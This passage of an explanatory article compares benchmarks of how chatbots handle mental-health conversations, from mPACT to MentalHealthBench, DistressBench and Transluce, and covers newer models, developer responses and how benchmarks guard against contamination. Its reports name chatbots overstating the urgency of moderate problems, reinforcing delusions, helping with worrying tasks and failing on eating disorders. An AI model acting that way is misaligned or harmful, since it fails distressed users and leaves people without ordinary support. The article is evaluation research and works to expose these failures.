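In September 2026, OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. OpenAI criticizes earlier tests for almost the opposite reason to mpathic. It argues that most of them focused on emergencies and judged models by broad criteria set in advance, so they revealed little about everyday conversations, such as those about difficult relationships, ordinary stress or how to support someone you care about.

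DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a machine-written news brief from China, reports that MentalHealthBench has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages, covering everyday, high-risk and emergency situations. The invented users include teenagers, adults and people caring for others. Clinicians from 22 countries helped write the 5,262 weighted scoring criteria, a little over four per conversation. *DistressBench*, which covers only suicide and self-harm, has nearly ten per conversation.

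A wider test can catch faults that mPACT would probably miss, such as treating every sad message as an emergency. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that chatbots do often overstate the urgency of moderate problems. Testing in many languages is also useful, since a chatbot that responds well in English may not do so in other languages.

OpenAI has a stake in the result because it helped decide what counts as a good answer, sells models that the benchmark can rank, and faces lawsuits over deaths that followed conversations with ChatGPT. The outside experts make the criteria more credible, but they don't remove OpenAI's stake. But the benchmark is open, so researchers with no connection to OpenAI can run it on any model and dispute the criteria.

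To stop developers from training models on the test, *K-Bench* keeps its prompts, scenarios and scoring examples private, and Rein and colleagues released only half of their conversations. Releasing half seems the best of the three approaches, because outsiders can inspect the public half, and a model that does much better on it than on the private half was probably trained on it.

### The evaluations compared

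In the table, "simulated" means that a language model played the user or wrote the user's messages.

| Evaluation | Date | Size | User | Grader | Subjects | Main finding for comparison with mPACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | November 2025 | 4 chatbots | Researchers and psychiatrists | Researchers and psychiatrists | Conditions common among teenagers | Better on explicit suicide content than on signs spread over a conversation |
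| mPACT | May 2026 | 6 models per subject | Clinicians | Clinicians | Suicide, eating disorders, misinformation | Best on suicide, worst on eating disorders |
| Transluce | August 2026 | 77 model variants, over 50,000 conversations | Simulated | LLM judges | Suicidal thoughts, psychosis, mania | Large improvement in obvious crises, but models still help with worrying tasks |
| *HealthBench-Psych* | August 2026 | 20 models, 610 conversations | Existing HealthBench conversations | Three LLM judges | Mental health in general | Leading models statistically tied |
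| *K-Bench* | September 2026 | 33 models in 125 configurations, 200 cases | Simulated | LLM judge | Suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse | Different leaders by subject; models weakest at exploring risk |
| MentalHealthBench | September 2026 | 1,215 conversations | Simulated | Criteria developed with clinicians | Everyday to emergency situations | Earlier tests focused too narrowly on emergencies |
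| *DistressBench* | October 2026 | 25 models, 718 conversations | Clinicians and crisis counsellors | Three LLM judges | Suicide and self-harm | Models better at avoiding harm than at taking useful action |
| Northeastern University | 2026 | 8 chatbots, hundreds of conversations | Researchers | Researchers | 16 mental health conditions | Safeguards mostly held for suicide and self-harm, and failed on most other conditions |
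| ImpactBench | 2026 | 10 models, 48,540 conversations | Simulated | LLM judge | Many areas of life, including mental health | Models differed more in avoiding harm than in being helpful |

Tests that used people and tests that used software reached similar conclusions about obvious crises, which makes it less likely that mPACT's main pattern is a result of its method. There is less support on eating disorders because only Common Sense Media, Northeastern and mPACT tested them as a separate subject, though Wang and colleagues and Stamatis and colleagues also found serious weaknesses.

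### Newer models and the developers' response

Since GPT-5.2, OpenAI has released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and the GPT-6 series. ImpactBench includes Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.6, which are successors to two other models in mPACT. Mistral has followed Medium 3 with Medium 3.5. By December 2026, the strongest public models from the three largest developers were GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4.

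Transluce's results suggest that these models would probably do better in an obvious crisis than the models mPACT tested. But the results don't cover the latest releases, because the newest variants in the study date from July 2026. *K-Bench* came out in September, before GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

A newer model isn't always safer. In *DistressBench*, Muse Spark 1.3 met 84.9% of the weighted criteria, while the older Muse Spark 1.2 met 88.4%. An update that improves a model's general abilities can apparently make its answers to people in crisis worse, or at least shorter.

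Progress also seems to vary by country. Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* reports that Chinese models did worse overall in Transluce's evaluation and reinforced delusions more often. mPACT's named results include none of these models, although companies outside China increasingly build products on Chinese models.

mpathic doesn't seem to have published a retest or a fourth subject since May. In mpathic's press release, Kara Emery of New York University described mPACT as a benchmark against which people could audit future models as well as current ones. Without new results, nobody can use it to tell whether the models have improved. Transluce may reach mPACT's weakest subject first: it plans to release its evaluation tools by the end of 2026, and Axios lists eating disorders among the subjects it may add.

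No developer seems to have responded publicly to mPACT, but three commented on Transluce's findings. OpenAI told Axios that the report showed "encouraging progress" and that it had more work under way. Google said Gemini continued to improve, and Anthropic said such reports helped to show where its safeguards held up and where they could be better. None of the three companies committed to a particular change in these statements. Schoene and Canca said they had repeatedly contacted the companies whose chatbots they tested and received no reply.

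Developers publish some of their own results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and known risks. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compared the August and October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI, which had worked with more than 170 mental health experts, reported that the newer version gave 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of the behaviour OpenAI wanted. The improvement is large, but OpenAI chose the standard and measured the results itself. The percentages are also relative, so they don't show how many poor answers remained.

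HealthBench has become a common test in such documents, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all used it. A good overall score could still hide a weakness in mental health, because only 610 of the 5,000 conversations concern it. A model that scored 50% on those 610 and 90% on the rest would still average about 85%. Developers could avoid this by separately reporting results on the mental health conversations, which *HealthBench-Psych* has already identified.
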